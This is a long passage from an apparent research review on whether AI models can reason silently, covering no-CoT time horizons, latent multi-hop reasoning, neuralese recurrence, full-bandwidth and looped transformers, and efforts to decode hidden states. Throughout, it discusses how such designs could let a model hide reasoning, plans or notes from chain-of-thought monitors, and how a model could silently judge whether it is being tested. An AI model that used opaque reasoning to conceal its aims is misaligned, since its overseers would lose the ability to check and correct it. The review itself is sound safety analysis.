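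The no-CoT researchers then ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Scores rose from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and from 39% to 77% on competition maths. With scores this high, the usual curve gave implausible results. The best fit put the horizon at 2.5 hours, but the curve was so flat that, by the formula above, Astra would solve about a quarter of the tasks that take a human 100 hours. Nobody has shown a model doing anything like that without written reasoning.

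To get a usable estimate, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. That lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks where Astra's scores hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes instead, which is probably too low because it discards many of Astra's best results. The team judges the horizon to be 15 to 40 minutes.

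A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* rejected the imaginary benchmarks. The commenter argued that, based on the real data, Astra might well solve half of new tasks that take two to four hours. The safest conclusion, in the commenter's view, was that the horizon was above 8 minutes, if a single figure meant anything. One of the researchers replied that Astra still does badly on some quite short puzzles, so a fair set of longer tasks would surely include some that it always fails. The central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks.

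The commenter is right that the upper end is mostly a product of the assumptions. The lower end is more solid, and even at 8 or 9 minutes, Astra would already be past the 7 minutes that the trend projected for 2028. The comparison with older models isn't perfectly even, though, because the team gave Astra a new prompt that told it to answer from immediate recall. The prompt helped Astra perform better, and it might have helped some of the older models too.

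Astra's silent ability is also much less impressive when judged by reliability. The length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time is only about a minute on the real benchmarks and a minute and a half on the imaginary ones. This measure is arguably more relevant for a plan that depends on several silent steps all succeeding.

The jump shows that the ability to reason without written steps can rise much faster than the old trend, but the cause is unclear. Astra reportedly loops some of its layers, so scaling alone may not explain its result. Without longer tasks, the next models will be even harder to measure. METR has similar trouble with tests that let models write out their reasoning, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

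### Recall, reasoning and rare facts

A model can answer a hard question immediately, without silent reasoning, if it has already seen the answer. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include some factual recall questions, and say that the headline figure tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly". The difference between recall and reasoning matters less for scaling drift when the model remembers something general, such as a useful theorem, because it will also have that memory in real use. Remembering a particular test question, however, is no evidence of what the model could do with a new problem.

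Questions that chain several facts together give a cleaner test, but even these allow shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could find the year and then the host, or it could answer "United States" because her name and the country often appear together in its training text. Yang and colleagues therefore removed questions where the name and the answer might have appeared together.

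Researchers can also rule out shortcuts by inventing the facts. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models including GPT-4o on made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models could combine a made-up fact with a real one, which is good evidence of silent reasoning, but they failed when both facts were made up. A model may therefore know two facts and still be unable to combine them silently, and how it learned them seems to matter.

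GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at chaining real facts. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal test, ran 24 prompts, mostly new questions, at least 20 times each on both models. One group of questions asked which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor a capital city's airport is named after. When the question named the city, Belgrade, Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question instead described the city as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20%.

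The author puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five linked steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The author made up many of the questions, so contamination is unlikely to explain the improvement. The results also show that a horizon in minutes is a poor guide to performance on a particular task. Astra often fails the hardest of these questions, which a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. Yet it solves many maths problems that take people much longer.

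Astra's horizon also varied widely across benchmarks. Among those that allowed a separate estimate, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in records of another AI's actions. Horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, who are slow at reading long records and quick at keeping track of a small grid. A model's strengths may be the reverse. So a pooled horizon of 20 or 30 minutes doesn't mean that a model can do, without written steps, whatever a person can plan in that time.

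### What a model could hide and what it does hide

The no-CoT horizon measures what a model can do when testers forbid it to write out its reasoning, not how much it reasons silently when it is free to write. Ward and colleagues say they have not observed models hiding reasoning.

Xu and colleagues looked for silent planning during ordinary written reasoning. They trained a small add-on to read a model's internal states at each point in its chain of thought and predict the final answer. On the odd-or-even problem, the predictions were no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when they became more than 90% accurate. On easier questions, the early states contained a rough hint of the answer but no detailed plan. In these cases, the models relied on their written steps to work out the answer. But the models had only about 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, so the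 finding may not carry over to systems like Astra. Even at that size, the larger model could skip its written reasoning on up to 16% of problems with almost no loss of accuracy.

The true limit on silent reasoning could be higher than the tests suggest, because forcing short answers may understate what models can do. A model might also learn to hide some of its working in innocent-looking text, which would add to what it can do in a single pass. For both reasons, Ward and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

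They think that three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for working out a long-term plan to gain power. They expect 25 minutes to allow much more. The most disputed part of the case for scaling drift depends on these judgements, which concern tasks that the benchmarks mostly don't contain. The measurements are evidence that models are getting better at answering short, self-contained questions without written steps. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model could keep a hidden plan going across many separate passes, each of which would have to recover the plan or work it out again.

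## Sudden change: models that pass internal states instead of text

Gradual scaling leaves a transformer dependent on text for its longest reasoning, but switching to a design that passes internal states from one step to the next would end that dependence. Since late 2024, several research groups have built small models of this kind, and *AI 2027* forecasts that a leading company will use the design in a frontier model.

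### The forecast for April 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a breakthrough in March 2027 that gives "neuralese recurrence and memory" to Agent-3, a model from a fictional company called OpenBrain. Recurrence is their name for the feedback that makes latent reasoning possible. Memory does something similar over longer periods, because the model keeps its notes between tasks as bundles of numbers instead of text. They compare today's models to a person with short-term memory loss, who must constantly write things down and reread them to get through a long problem.

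The case for a switch starts with how little information a token holds. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, which is roughly the size of one of the thousands of numbers that pass between layers. A small model with 1,536 such numbers per token, at 16 bits each, could send back 24,576 bits, nearly 1,500 times as much. Much of that extra capacity might be useless, though. An ordinary transformer can also access most of this information through attention, but only in layers above the one that produced it.

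Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that had made the switch, and guessed that the gains were too small to justify slower training. In pretraining the developer already has the whole text, so a model can be trained to predict every word of "This is an example" at the same time. If the input at "an" includes an internal state computed at "is", the model has to process the words in order, which makes poor use of the chips. They forecast that "by April 2027 the cost-benefit tradeoff looks much better for neuralese", because techniques will have improved and a larger share of training will come after pretraining.

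The date is uncertain because in the story it depends on automated researchers. In July 2025 the forecasters moved their median date for the first superhuman AI coder back by a year and a half, though they still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. The forecast on Metaculus' public question *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) was 1 December 2027 when 49 people had answered. The question covers public release, and OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-3 in-house, so the two dates are compatible.

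The scenario could also happen without recurrence. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer two alternatives, artificial languages and presentable but misleading chains of thought, and think either would have much the same effect. The story would change if models reasoned in mostly faithful English, because developers would notice misaligned aims much more easily.

### Coconut, the first widely cited attempt

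*AI 2027* illustrates its forecast with a figure from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues' *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). The paper describes Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method they developed at Meta.

An ordinary model uses the numbers in its top layer, its last hidden state, to choose a token. It then looks up the token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for that token, and feeds this into the bottom layer. Coconut skips the token and feeds the last hidden state directly into the bottom layer in place of the next embedding. A marker after the question starts this silent mode, and another marker ends it after a fixed number of passes. Hao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to stop, which worked about as well.

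Hao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on worked solutions in ordinary language and removed the written steps bit by bit. At first the model learned to write out every step. Next, one or two silent passes replaced the first written step. Silent passes then replaced the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. Hao and colleagues scored the model only on the remaining text, so training did not push the hidden states to encode the deleted sentences, only whatever made the later text easier to predict. Backpropagation also ran through the hidden states, and nothing in the training tied their numbers to meanings that a person would recognise.

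The tests covered school maths problems and two sets of logic puzzles. The harder set, ProsQA, requires the model to find a path through a web of made-up categories such as "yumpus" and "rempus".

| Method | School maths (GSM8k) | Easier logic (ProntoQA) | Harder logic (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same staged training, with blank tokens instead of hidden states | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
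| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| No reasoning | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result by saying that a hidden state can keep several options open, while a written step commits the model to one. In one puzzle, the most probable branch after the first silent pass had a probability of 33%, but after the second pass the model gave 87% to a category on a different branch. The model may well keep options open in this way, but that can't account for much of its score, because a model given blank tokens, which carry no hidden state from one pass to the next, did almost as well after the same staged training. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not have limited models on the logic puzzles.

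On the maths problems, feeding back the hidden state did add 10 points over blank tokens, but Coconut still scored almost 9 points below written reasoning. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a theoretical study of Coconut-style training, suggests a reason for the difference between tasks: choosing a word allows precise calculation but risks an early wrong turn. Arithmetic needs that precision, whereas committing early is a handicap in a maze of categories.

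In April 2025, Quanta Magazine reported on two models that reason in internal states and called them promising but "still fairly basic". *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* later gave one reason to doubt a switch to such models: nobody had made one work at scale, despite considerable effort. Coconut also left the training problem unsolved, because a solution with six silent steps needed seven forward passes, one after another.

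### The full-bandwidth transformer

The most developed answer to that problem came in August 2026 from Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, a project by researchers at Microsoft, Johns Hopkins and Princeton. Their model keeps writing words. At each step it picks a token as usual, then combines the token's embedding with the top layer's hidden state and feeds the mixture in at the bottom:

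next input = (W₁ × hidden state) ⊙ σ(W₂ × token embedding)

W₁ and W₂ are grids of numbers that the model learns, σ squeezes each value to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The token controls how much of each entry in the hidden state gets through. The two extra multiplications add less than 1% to the computation needed to produce a token.

A full-bandwidth version of the toy model could write "Let me see" while also passing the state that represents 72 into the next pass, so a monitor reading only the text would miss the 72. Wang and colleagues point out that the model takes the same number of sequential steps per token as an ordinary transformer. But the chain of steps that bypasses text no longer ends at each token and can run the whole length of the output. They acknowledge that this makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder. Redwood Research lists scaled-up versions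 of the design among the architectures it considers especially concerning.

To avoid processing words one at a time during training, Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback with repeated passes over the same text. For "This is an example", the first pass processes all four words at once in the ordinary way and produces a top-layer state for each. The second pass gives each word the first-pass state of the word before it, so "is" gets the state from "This" and "an" gets the state from "is". Because those states already exist, the second pass can also process all the words at once. A third pass does the same with the states from the second. Every pass trains the model to predict the next word, and with k passes it learns to handle chains of feedback k − 1 steps long.

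In use, those chains can run for thousands of steps, but at first they were unstable. A model trained with one pass on 75% of batches and two passes on the rest did well at the length used in training but broke down beyond it. Giving 3% of batches a third pass fixed this. Prediction error stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback, and hidden states were similarly stable in a run of 1,000. Wang and colleagues don't know why three passes are enough, and some training schedules that used less compute did not stabilise.

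The models have 1 billion parameters and 24 layers, and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. The table shows scores after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The coding scores are the share of problems solved within three attempts.

| Model | School maths | Competition maths | Coding (HumanEval) | Coding (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 400 billion tokens | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
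| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens, feedback off | 68.1% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 40.2% |
| The same model, feedback on | 70.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 41.4% |
| The same model, feedback on and prompt processed twice | 73.1% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary transformer, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 41.9% |

When it processed the prompt twice, the full-bandwidth model beat an ordinary model trained on two and a half times as many tokens in three of the four tests. The comparison somewhat favors the full-bandwidth model, since this version used about 1.5 times the usual computation per token in pretraining and three passes throughout the later stages. In a cleaner test, which switched feedback on and off in the same finished model, feedback added between 0.7 and 3.6 points. These improvements are modest and far from the transformation in *AI 2027*.

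Before instruction tuning, and without examples to copy, the models also often reached answers with shorter written reasoning when feedback was on, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the hidden states. The effect faded after training on ordinary worked solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that imitating such solutions makes a model write out every step again, and that training on its own outputs might keep the reasoning short.

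The extra passes come only in the last quarter of training, so a developer could start from an ordinary, partly trained model and would not have to commit to the switch at the start of a large training run. Wang and colleagues also cite five other designs from 2026 that reuse hidden states from earlier tokens in similar ways, and they see no strong reason to expect their own to be the best.

### Invented tokens, blended words and private memory

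Designers can also have a model reason in a sequence of separate symbols that have no human meaning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave models 64 new tokens with no initial meaning and had them reason in sequences of at most 128 tokens, a method they call abstract chain of thought. The model was first trained on sequences containing a question, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. When producing the answer, it could use the question and the new tokens but not the written solution, so anything useful from the solution had to pass through the tokens. It was then trained to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both steps, the researchers refined the model with reinforcement learning.

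On competition maths, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 90.8% this way, compared with 92.6% after similar training with written reasoning. With this method, it used 144 tokens per problem instead of 1,671. Shuffling these tokens cut accuracy by about 8 points, so their order carries information. But the models ran with their built-in thinking mode off, so the method hasn't matched the much longer reasoning they can do.

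A monitor can log and count these tokens but has no way to look up what they mean. Ramji and colleagues hope the regular patterns in how the tokens are used will make them easier to study. Redwood Research thinks the method could be hard to monitor, but it also thinks Coconut-style models may gain a real advantage over written reasoning with much less training.

Soft tokens are blends of ordinary words. If a model gives "add" a 60% chance and "multiply" 40%, it feeds forward 60% of the embedding for "add" plus 40% of the embedding for "multiply" instead of picking one word. *Soft Thinking* (2025) reported that this improved accuracy and shortened answers on maths and coding tests with no extra training, and that the reasoning stayed interpretable. It attributed the gains to exploring several paths at once. But *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models mostly followed the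 likeliest word in the blend and ignored the others, which would explain why people could still read the reasoning. If training taught models to make full use of the blend, the exact percentages could carry information that no list of words would reveal. Such training has its own difficulties, since *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to soft tokens, notes that reasoning may degrade or become repetitive when the blends are unfamiliar.

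Many AI agents already keep notes in text, which anyone can inspect. With opaque memory, a future agent might instead store hidden states and load them in a later session. Someone reading the chain of thought from one session would then miss whatever the agent had loaded from earlier ones. In *AI 2027*, all the agents working for one person or company share some of these stores. Redwood Research finds opaque memory somewhat less worrying than Coconut because the hidden states feed back into the model more slowly. It has similar concerns about models that update their own parameters while working on a task, especially if developers train them to make those updates useful, since the updates could also store notes that people can't read.

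### Would these designs work at the frontier?

No published experiment comes close to frontier scale. Coconut used GPT-2, the full-bandwidth transformer has 1 billion parameters, and the main tests of abstract chain of thought used models of 3 to 8 billion, with some additional runs at 32 billion. By comparison, the open model Qwen3-235B has 235 billion. The tasks were also short: maths problems, logic puzzles, small pieces of code and questions that combine a few facts. None of the experiments tested an agent that works for hours, for which long private reasoning would be most useful.

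Reinforcement learning, which gives today's reasoning models much of their skill, is another gap. Reinforcement learning often requires recalculating how likely a model was to produce a given text. In a full-bandwidth transformer, this calculation requires the hidden states as well as the words. Wang and colleagues suggest saving the states or approximating them with a few parallel passes. They found that the approximation error levels off after three passes, but they describe the training methods themselves as hypothetical.

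A bigger obstacle for designs that abandon words is that pretraining gives a model a rough ability to reason in words, but no comparable head start in reasoning with hidden states or invented tokens. Engels and colleagues call written reasoning "a strong local optimum", meaning that small departures from it make a model worse, even if a very different method would work better.

The experiments support this view. Coconut without staged training did no better on maths than a model that didn't reason at all. When Ramji and colleagues skipped the first part of their training and used only reinforcement learning, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.0% on competition maths, slightly below its starting score of 82.4%. Both methods worked only when the model could first learn from written solutions, which shows that a model can compress reasoning it has seen in words. A switch would be most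 valuable if a model could discover better reasoning of its own using internal states, but these experiments don't show that it could.

The full-bandwidth transformer largely avoids this obstacle because it still predicts and writes ordinary text, in addition to passing on its hidden state. That makes it the most plausible of these designs for a frontier model. It would also be as hard to monitor as scaling drift, since its chain of thought could remain fluent English. Wang and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more, because the top layer of a deeper model holds richer information. But the benefit could also shrink, because larger models already fit more reasoning into a single pass.

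Leading companies may know more than they have published. In September 2026, Redwood Research wrote that some companies were beginning to explore architectures with opaque recurrence or with agents that exchange internal states, but it didn't name the companies or say how far they had got. Looped transformers are a smaller step in the same direction.

### Can people read the internal states instead?

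Researchers can sometimes translate hidden states into words. When Hao and colleagues did this for Coconut's first silent step on a maths problem, they often found intermediate values from the calculation. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a more general tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One language model describes another model's internal state in words, and a second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The two train together, and a description succeeds only if it preserves enough information to rebuild the state. In tests where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

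The DiffusionGemma study is further evidence that opaque-looking states can be decoded. Engels and colleagues found that a few likely words could stand in for the model's vectors. They also ran monitoring tests that OpenAI researchers had published in 2025, and a monitor reading only the final text learned about as much from DiffusionGemma as from the ordinary Gemma 4. However, DiffusionGemma writes long answers in blocks, finishing each before starting the next, so much of its reasoning in these tests still passed through text.

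In one example, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" wherever the last digit was 3. The model sometimes put in the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so a digit it needed for the calculation appeared only in the intermediate drafts and not in the final text.

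Redwood Research doubts that such methods can fully replace readable reasoning. It expects models with a lot of room for silent reasoning to think in less human ways, for instance by following several lines of thought at once or using concepts with no human equivalent. Their reasoning would then be harder for a tool to translate into English than it is today. Redwood also expects these models to more easily lose the habit of writing down incriminating thoughts.

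The successes so far are inconclusive because neither comes from a frontier model that has learned, through heavy reinforcement learning, to do its hardest reasoning in hidden states. DiffusionGemma's design pulls the vectors it passes on towards the embeddings of real words, and a developer seeking maximum performance might remove that feature. Anthropic built its tool for models like Claude, which still do their longest reasoning in text.

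## Looped transformers: a design change that can grow by degrees

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces the next token. A developer has to choose this design, but using two loops can have as small an effect as adding some layers. The developer can later increase the number of loops to three or thirty. Looping starts with a design decision but can then grow as gradually as layer counts do, so it doesn't fit either forecast neatly. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, traces the idea to a 2018 paper. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, describes how the idea drew much more attention after reports that GPT-6 Astra uses it.

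### Eight layers of work from four

Suppose the toy model from earlier, whose four layers each do one operation, runs its middle two layers three times. Each token then goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. That is eight layers of processing, but the model still stores parameters for only four.

The sum that starts at 7 and ends at 41 happens to suit this arrangement, because it alternates between multiplying or dividing and adding or subtracting. Layer 1 multiplies 7 by 3 to get 21. In the first loop, layer 2 subtracts 5 and layer 3 multiplies by 4 to get 64. In the second loop, layer 2 adds 8 to get 72 and layer 3 divides by 6 to get 12. In the third, layer 2 adds 13 and layer 3 doubles the result to get 50. Layer 4 subtracts 9, and the model writes 41 without writing 72.

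Layers 2 and 3 have a harder task than ordinary layers would. Layer 2 has to subtract 5 on one loop and add 8 on the next, so it can't specialise in either. On every loop, it has to find the right number in the problem and add or subtract it. A looped model therefore works best when a problem repeats the same kinds of step.

### Looping within a token and passing states between tokens

A looped model restarts its loops at each token. In the toy example, every token gets eight layers of processing, however long the answer is. If the unlooped toy model instead passed its top-layer state to the next token, as Coconut does, a 100-token answer would contain an unwritten chain of computation 400 layers long. Looping only multiplies opaque depth by a fixed number, so a looped model still has to write down intermediate steps for anything that takes more sequential work than its loops allow.

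There is little reason to worry more about looping than about ordinary layers when the depth is equal. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. Its author guesses that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, since shared parameters restrict what it can compute.

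A common way to save memory, though, makes the boundary between the two designs less secure than it looks. A transformer caches what its attention mechanism reads from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute it. Each loop normally needs its own cache entries, so four loops take four times the memory. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept only the fourth loop's entries while their model, Ouro, was writing its answer. Its score fell from 78.9% to 78.8% on school maths and from 82.4% to 80.4% on competition maths.

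With that change, the first loop on a new token uses what the fourth loop computed for earlier tokens. Those results depended on fourth-loop results from the tokens before them, so a chain of unwritten computation can run the length of the answer. By Redwood Research's count, this arrangement adds depth with every token. Ouro wasn't trained to use the chain, so the chain probably carries little hidden reasoning in that model. But cutting the cache by three quarters with almost no loss in performance is attractive, and a company might train a model with the shared cache from the start.

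*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) shows another route from one design to the other. The model normally starts its loops on each token from random numbers. Without extra training, it could instead start from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two loops per token on average. The model tends to reach much the same result from any starting state, so this probably carries little information from one token to the next. Training that rewarded the model for using the earlier state could increase that amount.

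### Three early experiments

Geiping and colleagues built the best-known looped model, Huginn. It has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers: two at the start, four in the middle that repeat, and two at the end. They drew the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32, so the model would learn to work at many depths. At 32 loops, a token goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. The repeated block also receives the output of the first two layers on every loop, which keeps the original input available to it.

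The first two attempts to train Huginn at full size failed. In one, the model's internal state became the same for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore what the previous loop had produced, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt worked, using a different arrangement of rescaling steps and a much lower learning rate. With one loop, the finished model solved none of a set of school maths problems, even though it could write out its working. With 32, it solved 35% to 42%, depending on how strictly the graders read its answers. Scores on a test of choosing a plausible ending for a passage levelled off at about eight loops, while maths and coding scores kept improving for longer.

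*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison, run at Google. The researchers trained models on the same 250 billion tokens, including a 24-layer model with 1 billion parameters and several smaller models that looped their layers until they had also run 24. In the simple reasoning tests in the table, a model has to give, for example, the value of d after "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b".

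| Model | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 24 layers, run once | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |

Ouro's training was much closer to that of a commercial model. Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance and several universities trained versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight loops, but the prediction error kept spiking, so they cut the number to four. On most tests, the two models matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The ordinary models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much of the result came from looping.

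### Why a loop adds less than a new layer

Running 12 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 24 different layers once, but in the experiment by Saunshi and colleagues, the second run closed only about a third of the perplexity gap between the 12-layer and 24-layer models. Much of what a model needs to predict text is knowledge, which it stores in its parameters, and a second run adds no parameters. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having small models memorise invented biographies, and found that the models stored about two bits of information per parameter with or without loops.

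This is why looped models have usually lost when researchers compare them fairly. A model that runs four times needs about four times the computing in training, so it should be compared with an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computing on more parameters. By that standard, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Loop the Loopies!*, the larger Ouro model should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. The Huginn comparison seems too harsh, since only 1.5 billion of its parameters repeat, and Geiping and colleagues estimate that training it took about as much computing as training a 32-billion-parameter model. Even so, Huginn performed only about as well as an early open model with 7 billion parameters.

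Looped models do much better on reasoning. In the experiment by Saunshi and colleagues, every looped model beat the 24-layer model on the simple reasoning tests. The lead on maths word problems was less consistent, because most of the other looped versions scored at or below the 24-layer model's 29.3%. Zhu and colleagues ran a test closer to the work that worries safety researchers, training small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing intermediate steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a model with 12 separate layers got 34.8% right, while one with three layers run four times got 92.2%.

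Perplexity could therefore understate the effect of looping on monitoring. A looped model may predict text worse than an ordinary model of the same depth and still be better at carrying out many steps without writing them down. Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can, in principle, reproduce a given number of written reasoning steps with the same number of loops. The proof doesn't establish that training would produce such a model, and the small-scale results come from tasks that suit repetition unusually well.

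Some newer designs may have closed the perplexity gap too. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports lower prediction error than a standard transformer that executes the same number of layers, with only 40% to 75% as many parameters stored in those layers. Its models have a few hundred million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

### What looping saves

Looping most clearly reduces the memory needed to store parameters. Nanbeige4.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. As Raschka explains, it stores about half as many layer parameters as a 44-layer model, but does about as much computation and needs as large an attention cache. Looping also adds delay because the loops must run one after another. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that too many loops can make a model impractical on devices with limited memory, since the cache grows with each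 loop.

Having fewer parameters also reduces traffic between chips during training. Developers often have to split a large model across many chips, which then spend time exchanging data. Huginn was small enough to train without splitting its layers across chips, even in a run on 4,096 of them. Geiping and colleagues expect the most benefit where the connections between chips are slow.

Gao and colleagues used the memory freed by looping layers to build a better model. Their larger model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active on each token. It runs each layer twice in a row, so each chip can finish its own layers without sending the work round again. They started from an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters and 48 layers, halved the number of layers and ran each one twice. The amount of computation stayed the same, but the memory needed for intermediate results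 fell by half. Each chip could then process twice as much text at once, which kept it busier and saved time. Gao and colleagues used that time to make the model larger, ending with 27 somewhat wider layers.

They estimate that Loopie does about 1.42 times as much work as the 48-layer model in the same training time. It trailed for the first 600 billion tokens, then stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. Four smaller pairs of models gave similar results. This is good evidence that looping can be worth the extra computation, but Loopie is hardly a deep model, since it runs 54 layers per token, only an eighth more than the model it was compared with.

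The same numbers explain the 30% speed gain that a reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* attributed to Loopie. A system that does 1.42 times the work in a given time can do the original work in about 70% of that time (1/1.42). The gain comes from using the chips better, not from doing fewer operations. SMELT, a study Raschka summarises, instead held computation per token, total parameters and cache size roughly equal. It estimated that looping the middle half of the layers twice cut the training computation needed to reach a given prediction error by 6.8% to 18%.

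A press figure of 50% to 90% less computing is far larger than either result and probably rests on a different comparison. It more likely refers to written reasoning that the model no longer has to produce than to storage. Mint's *Caution* describes recurrent depth as a way to make reasoning more efficient by not spelling it out in human language. If looping doubled the computation for each token but let a model reach its answer in a fifth as many tokens, the total would fall by 60%. The 30% could then be correct for training time on the same work, and the larger range for shorter answers in use. This is a guess, and the experiments on Huginn, Ouro and Loopie don't confirm it. Storage could also explain the range, since running a block twice takes half the parameters of two separate blocks, and running it ten times takes 90% fewer than ten separate blocks, but that would save memory and not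 computing.

### Could loop counts reach the hundreds?

Huginn is the main evidence that developers could add loops to a looped transformer after training it. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random during training, then ran the model with 64, twice the training average, and it still worked well. But by their formula, about one training draw in 20 would have exceeded 64. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to use many loops if it is trained with them. People often cite it as proof that a looped model can go deeper than its training, but it doesn't show that a developer can train a model with few loops and then increase the number.

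Ouro always trained with four loops after the early trouble, and it did worse when Zhu and colleagues tested it with more. On a set of olympiad problems, the larger reasoning model scored 76.4% with four loops, 71.9% with five and 39.3% with eight. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which compared eight open models from four families, suggests that the effect of extra loops depends on the loop's design. Models that receive the original input again on every loop improved or levelled off when they ran for longer. Among models that pass on only the result of the previous loop, the versions tuned for reasoning got worse with each extra loop.

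Training with many loops is also difficult. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, trained a plain looped model with 318 million parameters and 12 layers. Its average score on five tests was 41.7% with three loops, 37.3% with six and 24.9% with nine, when it could barely predict text. They suspect this is partly because the model's internal numbers grow on each loop. The usual rescaling steps inside the layers did not prevent this growth. If the numbers grew by 20% on every loop, they would be about five times larger after nine loops and about 83 million times larger after 100.

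Some variants failed along with the plain model. One, which added the previous loop's result directly at every layer, collapsed in several settings. Another, at a smaller size, broke down with six loops but not with nine. Supplying the original input again on each loop worked better, keeping scores between 42% and 43.2% with up to nine loops, though training could still become unstable at 12. Fu and colleagues' own version, which gives every layer access to the previous loop's result, trained successfully with up to 12 loops. But its average score rose only from 41.5% with three loops to 43.4% with nine, while computation roughly tripled, and its results slipped at 12. A model trained with nine loops did much worse when run with 12.

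Low returns from extra loops may be a bigger obstacle than instability. Saunshi and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of depth adds about the same number of points. Going from 12 loops to 192 would take four doublings and 16 times the computation. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), which tested seven designs with up to 32 loops, also found that each extra loop helps less than the one before. In *LoopMTP* (2026), perplexity kept improving up to nine loops, but results on question answering, maths and code were slightly worse with nine than with seven.

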